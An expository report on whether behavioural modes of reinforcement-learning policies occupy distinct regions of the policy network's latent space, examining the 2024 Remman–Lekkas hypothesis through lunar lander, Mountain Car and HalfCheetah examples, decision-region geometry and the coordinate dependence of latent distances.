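# Behavioural modes as regions of a reinforcement-learning policy's latent space

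## The hypothesis and the space it is about

In reinforcement learning, a behavioural mode is a recognisable pattern in a trained agent's actions, such as braking, hovering or building up speed. In 2024 Sindre Benjamin Remman, Bjørn Andreas Kristiansen and Anastasios M. Lekkas proposed that different modes lie in different regions of the space of internal activations of the neural network that controls the agent. The proposal belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to make the decisions of trained networks understandable to people.

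### Agents, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives a state, a list of numbers describing its situation, and responds with an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. An episode is one run from a starting state to some end, such as a crash or a time limit. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it so the agent collects more reward over an episode.

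This report uses lunar lander, a standard reinforcement-learning exercise, as its running example. A small craft falls towards a landing pad in a two-dimensional simulation. Its state has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of rotation, and a yes-or-no contact signal for each leg. In the version with discrete actions, the policy picks one of four options at every step: do nothing, fire the main engine, or fire one of the two side thrusters. In the version with continuous actions, it outputs one number to control the main engine and another for the side thrusters. Robots mostly need continuous actions because a motor takes a numerical torque or speed.

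### From a state to an action

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and the simplest kind is a feed-forward network, which passes numbers through a fixed sequence of layers and keeps no memory of earlier steps. Suppose the lander's policy has two hidden layers of 64 units each. Every unit in the first layer multiplies the eight state numbers by eight weights of its own, adds a constant, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer does the same with the 64 results of the first. A final layer, the action head, then forms one more set of weighted sums. In symbols, with s for the state and φ for the nonlinear function:

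h = φ(W₁s + b₁)

z = φ(W₂h + b₂)

u = W₃z + b₃

The W's are tables of weights and the b's are lists of constants. With four discrete actions, the policy has 4,996 adjustable numbers, 260 of them in the action head.

With discrete actions, u contains one score per action. The policy can take the action with the highest score or turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. *Towards Real-time Control of a CartPole System on a Quantum Computer* (2026) describes a typical policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart. It has hidden layers of 128 and 256 ReLU units, outputs a score for each of the two actions, and applies a softmax. With continuous actions, the last step is different. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas,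 2025) describes a wheeled robot's policy that squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1 with a tanh function, then multiplies it by the robot's maximum forward or turning speed.

The hypothesis is about z, the output of the last hidden layer. For the lander, z is a list of 64 numbers, which can be read as the coordinates of a point in a 64-dimensional space. That space is the latent space, and the point that a state produces is its latent point. An episode of 300 steps produces a sequence of 300 latent points.

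This layer is worth examining first because z is the action head's only input. Anything the network has computed about the state can influence the action only through z, so two states with the same latent point get the same action scores, however different they look to an observer.

The policy also cannot reach most of its 64-dimensional latent space. No coordinate can be negative, because the units are ReLUs. And since the policy receives only eight numbers as input, every latent point it can produce lies on a folded surface of at most eight dimensions. The reachable part of a region of latent space is therefore a patch of that surface.

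People can't visualise 64 dimensions directly, so research on latent spaces relies on two kinds of tool. An embedding method maps high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions, keeping neighbours together as far as possible. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close to one another.

### The hypothesis and its use

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control Based on a Latent Space Objective* (June 2024), Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas hypothesise that behavioural modes lie within certain regions of a policy's latent space, where "specific actions or strategies are preferred". In lunar lander, they steered the craft from one mode to another, turning a failed episode into a successful one and a successful one into a failure. This work followed a February 2024 paper in which Remman and Lekkas looked for modes in a policy for Mountain Car, a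 task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

The phrase "actions or strategies" covers two timescales, since an action lasts one step and a strategy unfolds over many. A later experiment by Remman and Lekkas shows that the two can diverge. They put a large box in front of their wheeled robot, and its policy responded by reversing to the left. Hoping to make the robot crash, they used a search algorithm to find obstacles that would make the policy drive forward instead. The search returned more obstacles in front, so they added a second, smaller box. The robot started forward, as predicted, but then edged back and forth, turned right and drove around both boxes. Remman and Lekkas concluded that an agent's action at one step may not predict what it does next. They altered the robot's sensor readings rather than its latent points, but the same caution applies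 to latent space, where a region could determine the next action without determining the strategy.

If the hypothesis is right, a map of modes could help engineers group a policy's failures. Nobody can read a landing rule from 4,996 weights, and outside tests find failures one starting state at a time. Suppose a lander crashes from forty different starts, and each time its latent points pass through the same small region shortly before things go wrong. An engineer would then have one fault to repair, and could override the policy in that region or train it more on the states that lead there. Remman and Lekkas tried a modest version of this in Mountain Car, where they changed the opening actions in two suspect regions and the car collected more reward.

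How much of this one can have depends on which part of the hypothesis is true, because it contains several claims.

### Four claims

- The separation claim: different behaviours produce latent points in different regions.
- The preference claim: within a region, the policy favours certain actions or strategies.
- The discovery claim: researchers can find the regions from recorded activations, without labelling behaviours first.
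- The switching claim: bringing the policy into a region brings about the behaviour that belongs to it.

The lander shows why a well-organised map of latent space does not support all four at once.

Latent states can form separate regions even if the policy prefers no particular action in any of them. The action head computes four scores from 64 coordinates, so at least 60 independent directions in latent space have no effect on any score. Suppose one of these directions encodes whether the craft approaches from the left or the right. The two kinds of approach would then occupy two well-separated regions. Within each, the policy might still use every engine about equally often, depending on height and tilt, so knowing the region would not help predict the action.

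In the opposite case, a patch has a clear preferred action but contains two behaviours, so separation fails. For example, braking out of a fast fall and hovering over the pad both use the main engine, and the network could map both sorts of state to the same patch.

Discovery can fail even where separation and preference both hold. A craft that passes gradually from coasting to braking may leave an unbroken band of latent points. Someone who watches the recording and labels each moment can find where on the band coasting stops. A clustering algorithm that looks for gaps will find none, and may instead split the points at the moment when a leg touches the ground. Conversely, many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the points fall into groups. Even where discovery succeeds, the regions it finds may have no preferred action, like those of the left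 and right approaches.

Switching is the most demanding claim because it is causal, while the others can hold as correlations. Suppose the braking region is real, distinct and easy to find, and an experimenter overwrites z for one step with a latent point from inside it. The main engine fires once. At the next step the policy, which has no memory, computes a new latent point from the new state, and if the policy normally coasts in that state, the craft goes back to coasting. To sustain braking, the experimenter would have to hold z in place for longer or choose actions that bring the craft into states whose own latent points lie in the braking region. The second method changes the craft's physical situation as well as its latent point, which makes it harder to tell what caused the new behaviour.

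Switching can also hold where other claims fail. Suppose a safe landing follows every time an engineer steers the craft into a region that corresponds to the final approach, although no single action dominates there and the engineer found the region only by labelling landings by hand. Here switching holds, discovery fails, and preference holds for strategies but not for actions. Discovery and switching both require some separation, since otherwise there would be no distinct region to find or enter.

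### What became of the hypothesis

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the 2024 studies, and the hypothesis has not become a research programme under its own name. Its originators moved on to other methods. Sindre Benjamin Remman's staff page at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) lists the June paper as a 2024 book chapter, followed by two papers with Lekkas on counterfactual explanations, which identify what change in a robot's surroundings would have changed its action. These explanations use the policy's inputs and outputs and need no access to its latent space. The first paper, from 2025, cites neither of the 2024 papers on modes. The second, from 2026, extends the approach to several steps.

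Other researchers have asked similar questions, mostly by analysing recorded behaviour. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) studied a policy that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps, embedded the states in two dimensions and clustered the result. They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and chose ten, which made the next cluster most predictable from the current one. The clusters followed one another in a roughly periodic order with some branching. For earlier work on behavioural modes inside networks, they cite maps of Atari-playing agents by Zahavy and colleagues, which are older than the 2024 papers.

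Yasui and colleagues clustered the runner's states (its posture and joint speeds), not the activations of its policy, so their result supports discovery less than it appears to. A running body goes through a cycle whatever controls it. Their selection rule also favours groupings with a predictable order, which accounts for some of the order they found. The study establishes that the motion has phases, but its method cannot show that the policy "internally acquires" a phase structure, as they state. A follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), extends the search for phases to several locomotion tasks.

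Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also start from observed behaviour. They cut recorded sequences of states and actions into segments, group the segments into behaviours and attribute individual actions to those groups. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the method did better than explanations based on whole trajectories, in both fidelity and human preference, across four environments. This is decent evidence that an algorithm can recover meaningful behaviours without labels, but it leaves open whether those behaviours have their own regions in a policy's latent space. Counting behaviours is also a problem in software testing. *Learning from the Test* (2026), which presents a tool for finding faults in trained agents, counts faults by starting state. Because that number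 does not directly reflect how varied the agent's behaviour is, the paper also counts behavioural patterns separately.

Fewer researchers have looked at the activations themselves. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, examined whether networks place inputs of similar meaning close together in their feature space, and proposed a new architecture. *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks the hidden activations of a policy through five stages of training and reports that they drift into two increasingly balanced groups. The network contained a layer that encourages clustering, and the experimenters had fixed the number of groups at two, so the finding is weak evidence that ordinary policies separate this way on their own.

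Recurrent policies do carry a memory from step to step, and *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports cyclic patterns in their hidden activations across different tasks, training methods and architectures. But the analysis treats the network and its environment as one joint system, so the cycles may not originate in the network.

*Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) also uses the term "latent behavioral modes" but does not share the hypothesis. Its latent space is the random noise that a generative policy takes as an input, and its modes are different ways of carrying out the same task. The noise changes at every step, while the modes can be seen only over a whole trajectory, so its method also has to connect single steps to extended behaviour.

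## What counts as a behavioural mode

To test whether different modes lie in different regions, a researcher needs a way to tell whether two stretches of behaviour belong to the same mode. The two 2024 papers define "mode" differently, and only one of the definitions leaves open whether different modes lie in different regions.

### Two definitions

Remman and Lekkas (February 2024) defined modes as "consistent approaches or tactics to specific situations or states" in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*. This definition covers only what the agent does and when, so a lander that fires its main engine whenever it falls fast has a braking mode, regardless of what happens inside its network. Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (June 2024) based their definition on the network's latent space instead in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral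 Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*. They observed that policies often perform one behaviour within one hypervolume, or region, of this space, and they called the hypervolume and its behaviour together a behavioural mode.

The June definition makes the separation claim true by definition, so no recording could count against it. If coasting and braking produced latent points in the same patch, they would be one mode, "coast or brake", under this definition, rather than two modes that fail to separate. If braking produced points in two distant patches, there would be two braking modes.

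The solution is to identify the behaviour first, from states and actions, and only then look at where its latent points fall. Remman and Lekkas partly did this in Mountain Car. They clustered the latent trajectories, then used their knowledge of the task to classify what the car was doing in each cluster. One cluster contained at least three behaviours: pushing right while moving right, pushing left while moving right, and pushing left while moving left. They saw this as a weakness of clustering in the full latent space, and preferred a version that compressed the space first. That version also had clusters that looked mixed, and they attributed one of them to poor behaviour by the policy. Either explanation may be correct, but mixed clusters would also be expected if the behaviours did not occupy separate regions in that part of the latent space, a possibility the paper does not discuss.

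### Defining behaviour without the network

In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue that explainable reinforcement learning has no formal definition of behaviour. They pooled surveys covering 105 papers on explaining single actions and 192 on explaining whole policies, but found no method that explains a behaviour of the user's choosing. Their definition builds on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who treated behaviours as dispositions, so a smoker is someone likely to light a pipe in certain conditions. From this they derive four properties of a behaviour. It consists of actions the agent tends to choose, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and has a limited scope, such as a particular set of states.

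They then define a behaviour measure as any function m that gives a policy a number, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. In their examples, m averages some function of the policy's output over a fixed set of observations. A braking measure for the lander could be:

m(π) = average of π(main engine | s) over all states s in D

Here D is a fixed set of states in which the craft is low and falling fast. A policy that scores 0.95 has a strong braking mode, and one that scores 0.2 has a weak one. The formula doesn't include activations, so the measure avoids the circularity. To test separation, an experimenter could collect a second set of states in which the policy coasts and check whether their latent points overlap with those from D. But the two sets would differ in height and speed, so a gap between their latent points might reflect the situation rather than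 the behaviour.

The measure also depends only on action probabilities, not on the consequences of the actions. "Landing safely" is therefore not a behaviour in this sense, although Remman and colleagues judged their switches partly by whether the craft landed.

A mode is best understood as a disposition to act in a certain way over a recognisable range of situations, recurring across episodes. An observer must be able to identify it without looking at activations, so whether it has its own region of latent space is an empirical question.

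### Neighbouring notions

Unlike a single action, a mode may be visible only in aggregate. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well, except that it answers 10% of queries with "The Final Countdown". Playing the song once is not odd, so explaining any one choice would not reveal the problem.

The closest established concept is the option, a skill with start and stop conditions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which it may start, π chooses actions while it runs, and β gives the probability that it stops in each state. In the simplest scheme, an agent that selects an option follows it until it stops. A mode does not commit the agent in this way, because an observer draws its boundaries afterwards. The distinction between options and modes is not sharp,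 since a single network can encode options implicitly in its weights, as Klissarov and colleagues note. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) identified options from clusters of activations that had clear entrances and exits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) defined a skill by the cluster where it starts and the cluster where it ends. This makes a skill the passage from one region to another, whereas the 2024 hypothesis places the behaviour inside a region.

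Statisticians use "mode" for a peak in a probability distribution. When a robot is heading straight for a pillar, its policy might assign high probability to steering left and to steering right, and almost none to going straight. A feed-forward policy maps each state to a single latent point, so both peaks come from the same point and no map of the latent space could separate them. In research on mode discovery in generative policies, the word has a related meaning and refers to different ways of carrying out one task.

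Finally, in some latent spaces each point represents a whole policy. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, trained a network to turn a short list of numbers into a full set of policy weights, compressing the weights by up to five orders of magnitude. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, represent each policy as one vector and place policies with similar returns close together, so they can search the space for a policy that meets given requirements. A lander policy that coasts, brakes and hovers is a single point in either kind of space. Neighbouring points are other policies, so these spaces don't show how one policy organises its own behaviours.

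### Phases of a running gait

A phase is a position in a repeating movement. Running, for example, is a mode, and the moment in a stride when the front foot lands is a phase of it. Yasui and colleagues looked for phases in HalfCheetah, and their study shows how much a researcher's findings can depend on the choice of method.

The runner's state consists of 17 numbers describing its height, joint angles and speeds, and its action sets six joint torques. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. It reached an average return of 9,668, close to the score of about 10,000 in the original TD3 paper. The 5,000 recorded states were embedded with UMAP, a method designed to keep each point near its neighbours (here the nearest 15). Ward's method then grouped the embedded points by repeatedly merging the two clusters whose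 union added least to the variance within clusters.

To choose the number of clusters, K, they used transition entropy, which measures how uncertain the next cluster is, given the current one. Let Nᵢ be the number of states in cluster i, N the total, and pᵢⱼ the share of steps from cluster i that lead to cluster j. Then:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

H(K) = Σᵢ (Nᵢ / N) Hᵢ

K = 10 gave the lowest entropy.

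Rendered frames showed that the ten clusters corresponded to physical phases of the runner's movement. In phase 0 the runner is in the air with its limbs spread. It lands on its front leg in phase 1, pulls in its rear leg in phases 2 and 3, leans back in phase 4 and takes off again in phase 5. Of 545 recorded steps from phase 5, 276 led straight back to phase 0 and 244 led to phase 6, in which the runner leans further back in the air. It then lands on its rear leg or both legs in phase 7, rises again through phases 8 and 9, and returns to phase 0. Every phase except phase 5 led to one particular phase more than 70% of the time.

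To explain the branch, Yasui and colleagues fitted a simple additive model of the policy's torques to each phase. The models accounted for 61% to 90% of the variance. The body's pitching speed influenced the torques more when the runner went on to phase 6, and they inferred that the policy switches its destination according to this momentum. That may be true, but a body that pitches faster will end up in a different posture even if the policy applies the same torques, so the branch could be mostly due to physics.

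More basically, the entropy score can favour clusterings that reveal nothing. If one cluster contains every state, the next cluster is always the same one, so p₁₁ = 1. Since log 1 = 0, the entropy is zero, the best possible score. Starting the search at K = 2 excludes this case but not similar ones. With natural logarithms, a split into five scattered odd states and one cluster for all the rest would score about 0.008, compared with about 0.42 from the published transition counts for the ten phases. The entropy rule would favour such lopsided splits, but Ward's method keeps them out of consideration because it tends to produce compact clusters.

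The score also favours short-lived clusters. A cluster that always lasts exactly one step and has the same successor every time contributes zero entropy. A mode that lasts 20 steps on average before moving to a fixed successor has a 95% chance of continuing at each step, which gives an entropy of 0.20. The results show this preference, as only 244 of the 4,995 recorded transitions stay within a cluster and an average visit lasts 1.05 steps. The ten phases are closer to single moments in a stride than to modes like braking or hovering.

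Earlier work guarded against some of this. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) applied the same size-weighted entropy to the last-layer activations of game-playing networks, but fixed the number of clusters at 20. Baram and colleagues considered the entropy alongside three other measures. The first was how closely the values computed from the clusters matched the network's estimates of future reward. The second was the spread of points within each cluster, which penalises putting every point in one cluster. The third compared transitions that stay in a cluster with transitions that enter it. This rewards persistence, so the HalfCheetah phases would do badly on it.

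Yasui and colleagues clustered states, not activations, so their study provides evidence about modes and phases but not about latent regions. Its labels could still be useful for testing claims about latent regions, because they do not depend on activations. Someone could record the activations for the same 5,000 steps and check, for example, whether the phase 5 states that lead to phase 6 occupy a separate region of latent space.

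### Hard cases

The same action can belong to two modes. In Mountain Car, the only choice is how hard to push left or right, and a push to the right may begin a climb to the goal or form part of the rocking that builds up energy. Remman and Lekkas found two episodes that started in the same cluster with the same push to the right. They labelled the cluster as an attempt to climb the hill, but in one episode the policy soon pushed left and the car rolled back. They concluded that the policy had misunderstood its situation there, and showed that a different first push earned more reward. That result shows the push was a poor choice, but not that the car was ever in a climbing mode. A simpler reading is that the cluster determined the next action but not the strategy.

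The opposite case, one mode with several actions, is just as common. To hover, a lander has to fire its main engine, let itself drop a little, and correct its tilt with the side thrusters. Hovering is one mode because these actions together keep the craft in place. Defining modes by their actions would split a steady hover into dozens of pieces.

Transitions are harder to classify. Remman and Lekkas described another Mountain Car cluster as "transition behavior", in which the car reverses the direction of its push. In one of the two episodes that began there, the car went straight up the goal hill, and in the other it first went up the opposite hill to gain energy. The reversal meets the four conditions of Rachum and colleagues, since it is a tendency to act in a certain way that recurs in a limited set of states and can be strong or weak. If a mode is a strategy, however, the reversal hardly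 qualifies, because it belongs equally to two different plans. Counting every such change as a mode would also add a mode at each boundary between existing modes. It seems better to treat a transition as a boundary unless it serves a purpose of its own, as braking does between a fall and a landing.

The two definitions give different counts for one case in the June paper. A lander hovered without ever landing while its latent points cycled through four regions, and Remman and colleagues counted four modes. An observer who saw only the craft would probably count one mode, a failure to land. The four regions could be phases of that hover, just as the HalfCheetah clusters are phases of a run. To justify counting four modes, one would have to show that the policy responds differently in each region, in a way someone could describe without referring to the map.

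There may be no correct number of modes. *Learning from the Test* groups failed trajectories by the similarity of their state sequences and merges groups until they are a set distance apart. The number of behavioural patterns falls as that distance grows, but for Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, hundreds remained even at the largest of the three distances. A count of modes therefore means little without the level of detail used to produce it.

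### Why a mode lasts

A braking lander may fire its engine for many steps in a row, which makes it tempting to imagine that the policy has entered a braking mode and stays there. A feed-forward policy has nowhere to keep such a mode. If f stands for the hidden layers, g for the action head and E for the environment, each step runs as follows:

zₜ = f(sₜ)

aₜ = g(zₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ)

The policy computes a new latent point at each step from the current state alone, so a mode lasts only as long as the environment keeps returning states that the policy maps to the same region of latent space.

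Suppose a policy fires the main engine whenever the craft falls faster than 1 metre per second, and each firing slows the fall by 0.05 metres per second. A craft falling at 2 metres per second will brake for 20 steps. The policy decides separately at each step, but it keeps choosing to fire because one firing barely changes the speed. At 1 metre per second the engine cuts out, gravity speeds the craft up, and the engine fires again. The craft then alternates between braking and coasting, because nothing in the policy makes it continue doing either.

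The same reasoning explains why the HalfCheetah clusters were so brief. A running body changes its posture a lot in one step, so it leaves each cluster almost immediately. The reasoning also implies that two landers in the same state will act alike (or with the same probabilities, if the policy is random), however they got there. History can still matter if the state reflects it. The car's speed in Mountain Car depends on its earlier pushes, and the game-playing networks that Baram and colleagues studied receive several consecutive frames at once.

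A recurrent policy can keep a mode in its hidden state h, which it updates from the current observation and the previous h, and which determines its action. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) built tasks in which the environment moves through four hidden modes and the agent has to match each with the right action. Recurrent policies learned these tasks perfectly, both when the current observation was enough to identify the mode and when it was useless and the network had to keep count internally. But a network with memory may not use it. In some Atari games, the paper's policies reacted only to what was on the screen, and in others they effectively ignored the screen and played out a fixed routine.

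Even when memory is important, modes and regions need not match one to one. In *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent agents to find the source of a smell carried by the wind. They divided the agents' behaviour into three modules (tracking the plume, recovering it after losing it, and being lost), but the network's activity fell into only two regimes. They also trained feed-forward networks on the last 2 to 12 observations. A few steps of history were enough in a steady wind, but agents needed longer memory when the wind changed direction unpredictably.

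Memory matters most when a mode depends on what the agent has already done. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search for food and water in a large simulated world but see only a small window of it. The agents first explored in widening loops, then switched to direct trips back to places they had found. Performance dropped sharply when a feed-forward network replaced the recurrent one. A patch of empty ground can look the same during exploration and on a return trip, so the agent can distinguish the two only through its hidden state. A recurrent policy can therefore map identical observations to different regions, whereas a feed-forward policy, like those of the landers in the June paper, always maps identical inputs to the same latent point, so its regions can only sort the situations the craft is in.

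## What it means for a region to prefer an action

The preference claim is that a policy favours certain actions within a region of its latent space. For single actions at the last hidden layer, this is true of every policy with a linear action head, even one with random weights, because of how the action head computes its scores.

### Decision regions

For discrete actions, the action head has a list of weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ for each action i. Its score at the latent point z is:

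uᵢ = wᵢ·z + bᵢ

The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Action i wins where its score is at least as high as that of every rival j:

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + bᵢ − bⱼ ≥ 0

Each of these inequalities holds on one side of a flat boundary in latent space, called a half-space. The decision region of an action is the overlap of its half-spaces. This region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because if two points satisfy one of the inequalities, so does every point between them.

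Each action therefore has a single, unbroken decision region, or none if some other action scores higher at every latent point. Whenever the lander fires its main engine, its latent point is in the same decision region, whether it is braking from a fast fall or hovering over the pad. The points the policy can reach within that region may still form separate patches, because they lie on a folded surface.

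A latent point can move any distance along the 60 or more directions that don't affect the scores and stay in the same decision region.

Suppose a policy for pushing a cart has only two units, z₁ and z₂, in its last hidden layer and no constants in its action head. The weights are (−1, 0) for pushing left, (0, 1) for doing nothing and (1, 0) for pushing right, so the scores are −z₁, z₂ and z₁. The units are leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. With ordinary ReLUs, z₁ could never be negative, so pushing left could never score higher than pushing right. The policy prefers to do nothing where z₂ is at least as large as both z₁ and −z₁. Elsewhere, it prefers to push right if z₁ is positive and left if z₁ is negative. The decision regions are three wedges that meet at the origin.

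At z = (2, 1), the scores are −2, 1 and 2, and the softmax turns them into the probabilities in the first row:

| Latent point | Left | None | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| (4, 2) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| (1.1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The first three points are all in the decision region for pushing right, but the strength of the preference varies a lot. A policy that always takes the top-scoring action would push right at all three, while one that samples from the probabilities would push right only half the time at (1.1, 1). A stricter definition could include only the points where an action has probability of at least 0.9. Those smaller regions are convex too, although their borders can be curved.

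### Continuous actions

With continuous actions there are no scores to compare, but the geometry is similar. The output for the main engine is:

u = tanh(w·z + b)

In the version of lunar lander that Remman and colleagues used, the main engine stays off when this output is negative. Since tanh preserves sign, the engine fires exactly in the half-space where w·z + b is positive. In one of the crashes they studied, the output was negative for the whole episode, so the latent points never entered that half-space.

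A range of thrust corresponds to a slab, the space between two parallel flat borders. For example, u lies between 0.5 and 0.9 where w·z + b lies between about 0.55 and 1.47. Applying tanh changes the thickness of the slabs but leaves their borders flat, because tanh always increases and so each output corresponds to a single value of w·z + b. Outputs above 0.9 correspond to a half-space, since tanh approaches 1 without reaching it. Combining a range for the main engine with a range for the side thrusters gives the overlap of two slabs, which is also convex.

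### What the hypothesis has to add

These flat borders do not depend on training. A lander whose network still has its random starting weights will crash, but its latent space has the same kinds of borders. Finding that a policy fires the main engine in one part of latent space and not in another therefore shows only that the policy has a linear action head.

The hypothesis becomes informative if it includes a claim about where the latent points fall, for example that they cluster well inside the decision regions, with few near the borders. The algebra doesn't require such clusters, since the borders exist wherever the points are. Neural collapse is one reason to think training might produce them.

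Regions are also informative if they correspond to lasting behaviour, such as hovering, rather than to one action at one step. Latent points would then stay in a region for many consecutive steps or keep returning to it.

Finally, a region could help predict what the policy will do later. Two groups of states might have the same action probabilities but latent points in different regions. If the craft later behaves differently depending on which group it started in, the regions carry information that the action probabilities do not. The regions should also predict later behaviour better than a simple grouping of states by height and speed. A feed-forward policy computes its latent points from the current state alone, so a region can at most be a more useful summary of that state.

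A cluster found by an algorithm has no guaranteed preferred action, because it may lie across several decision regions.

### Distance depends on the coordinates

Clustering algorithms and embedding methods usually rely on distances between latent points. A policy's behaviour does not determine those distances.

In the cart example, multiplying the second coordinate of every latent point by ten and dividing the matching weights by ten leaves every score, probability and action the same in every state, but it can change which points are nearest to each other. The point (2, 1) becomes (2, 10) and the weights for doing nothing become (0, 0.1), so the point's score for doing nothing is still 1. Before the stretch, its nearest neighbour was (2, 1.5), which was 0.5 away, while (3, 1) was 1 away. Afterwards, the point that was at (2, 1.5) is 5 away and the one that was at (3, 1) is still 1 away,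 so the latter is now nearer.

The stretch can also change how points group. If we add a fourth point at (3, 1.5) and split the points into the two tightest pairs, they pair up by their first coordinate before the stretch and by their second afterwards. A researcher could therefore find two different sets of "modes" in two policies that act identically.

We can stretch a ReLU network's latent space this way without changing the network's design. We multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The two changes cancel because multiplying the input of a ReLU or leaky ReLU by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. One of the two policies in the June paper had 128 leaky ReLUs in its last hidden layer, so each of the 128 dimensions of its latent space could be rescaled independently without affecting the flight. The other policy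 used Mish, a smooth function without this property, so stretching its latent space would require an extra linear layer.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) states the argument for any invertible matrix D. If z becomes Dz and the next layer's weights W become WD⁻¹, the output is unchanged. D can be a rotation or a shear, which ordinary ReLU layers can't generally absorb, so the argument covers more cases than training a standard policy could produce.

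Cain also measured the effect in image classifiers. A small digit-recognition network made identical predictions before and after such a transformation, but the sets of ten nearest neighbours had an average overlap of only 0.72. This overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in at least one set, so roughly two of the ten were replaced. The paper overstates this as a change in roughly 28% of neighbours. A stronger transformation, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, changed the single nearest neighbour for about 37% of images in a second network.

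In practice, the training process sets the scale. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows a related problem with cosine similarity, which compares the angles between vectors. For some linear models the similarities are not unique, and for others they depend on regularisation, the penalties that keep a model's numbers small during training. Distances in a policy's latent space may likewise reflect its training as much as its behaviour.

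*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is how people train the vectors, and that constraining them to unit length during training removes the freedom to rescale. It is right about vectors trained that way, but the last hidden layer of an ordinary policy has no such constraint. Rescaling the recorded latent points to unit length afterwards would not help. In the cart example, the nearest neighbour by angle also changes with the stretch, this time from (3, 1) to (2, 1.5).

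Cain suggests whitening as a remedy, which rescales the recorded activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The distances are then the same whichever version of the network a researcher started from, but they still depend on which episodes the researcher recorded. Whitening also magnifies variation in directions where the activations barely vary, including ones that the action head ignores.

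Another option is to measure closeness by the policy's action probabilities. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that two points should count as close if they produce similar probabilities. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. In the cart example, the divergence from (2, 1) is 0.03 for (2, 1.5) and 0.09 for (3, 1), with or without the stretch, so scale no longer matters. But the distance between two latent points is zero whenever their action probabilities match. The lander's approaches from the left and the right could therefore merge into one group, even if they are far apart in the latent space.

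Stretching the latent space leaves flat borders flat and convex regions convex, and two groups separated by a flat border can still be separated by one. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity partly because it survives basic changes of coordinates. They found approximately convex regions in networks for images, audio, text, human activity and medical images, and further training on a specific task generally made the regions more convex. Testing a policy for convexity would be most informative in its earlier layers, because the action head already guarantees convex decision regions in the last one.

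### Linear regions of ReLU networks

Research on neural networks also uses "region" in another sense. Each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. While the same units stay on, the whole network computes one linear function plus a constant. A linear region is a set of inputs that share one on-off pattern. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that each pattern corresponds to a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, in input space.

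The linear regions of a ReLU policy are regions of states rather than latent points. No ReLUs come after the last hidden layer, so one linear formula maps every latent point to action scores. Networks with smooth activation functions like Mish have no exact linear regions, yet Remman and colleagues reported modes in their Mish policy too.

Linear regions and decision regions don't line up. Suppose a policy sees only the speed of its fall, v, and computes:

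u = ReLU(v − 1) − 0.5 × ReLU(v − 2) − 0.5

There are three linear regions: speeds below 1, from 1 to 2, and above 2. The engine fires when u is positive, which happens at speeds above 1.5. The preferred action therefore switches from coasting to braking in the middle of the second region and remains braking across the border at speed 2.

Linear regions could still matter if training created more of them around the situations a policy encounters often, since smaller regions allow finer control. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) tested this on four simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer. They used PPO, a standard training algorithm, and 18 network designs with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers. They trained each design for two million steps per run, using five random seeds.

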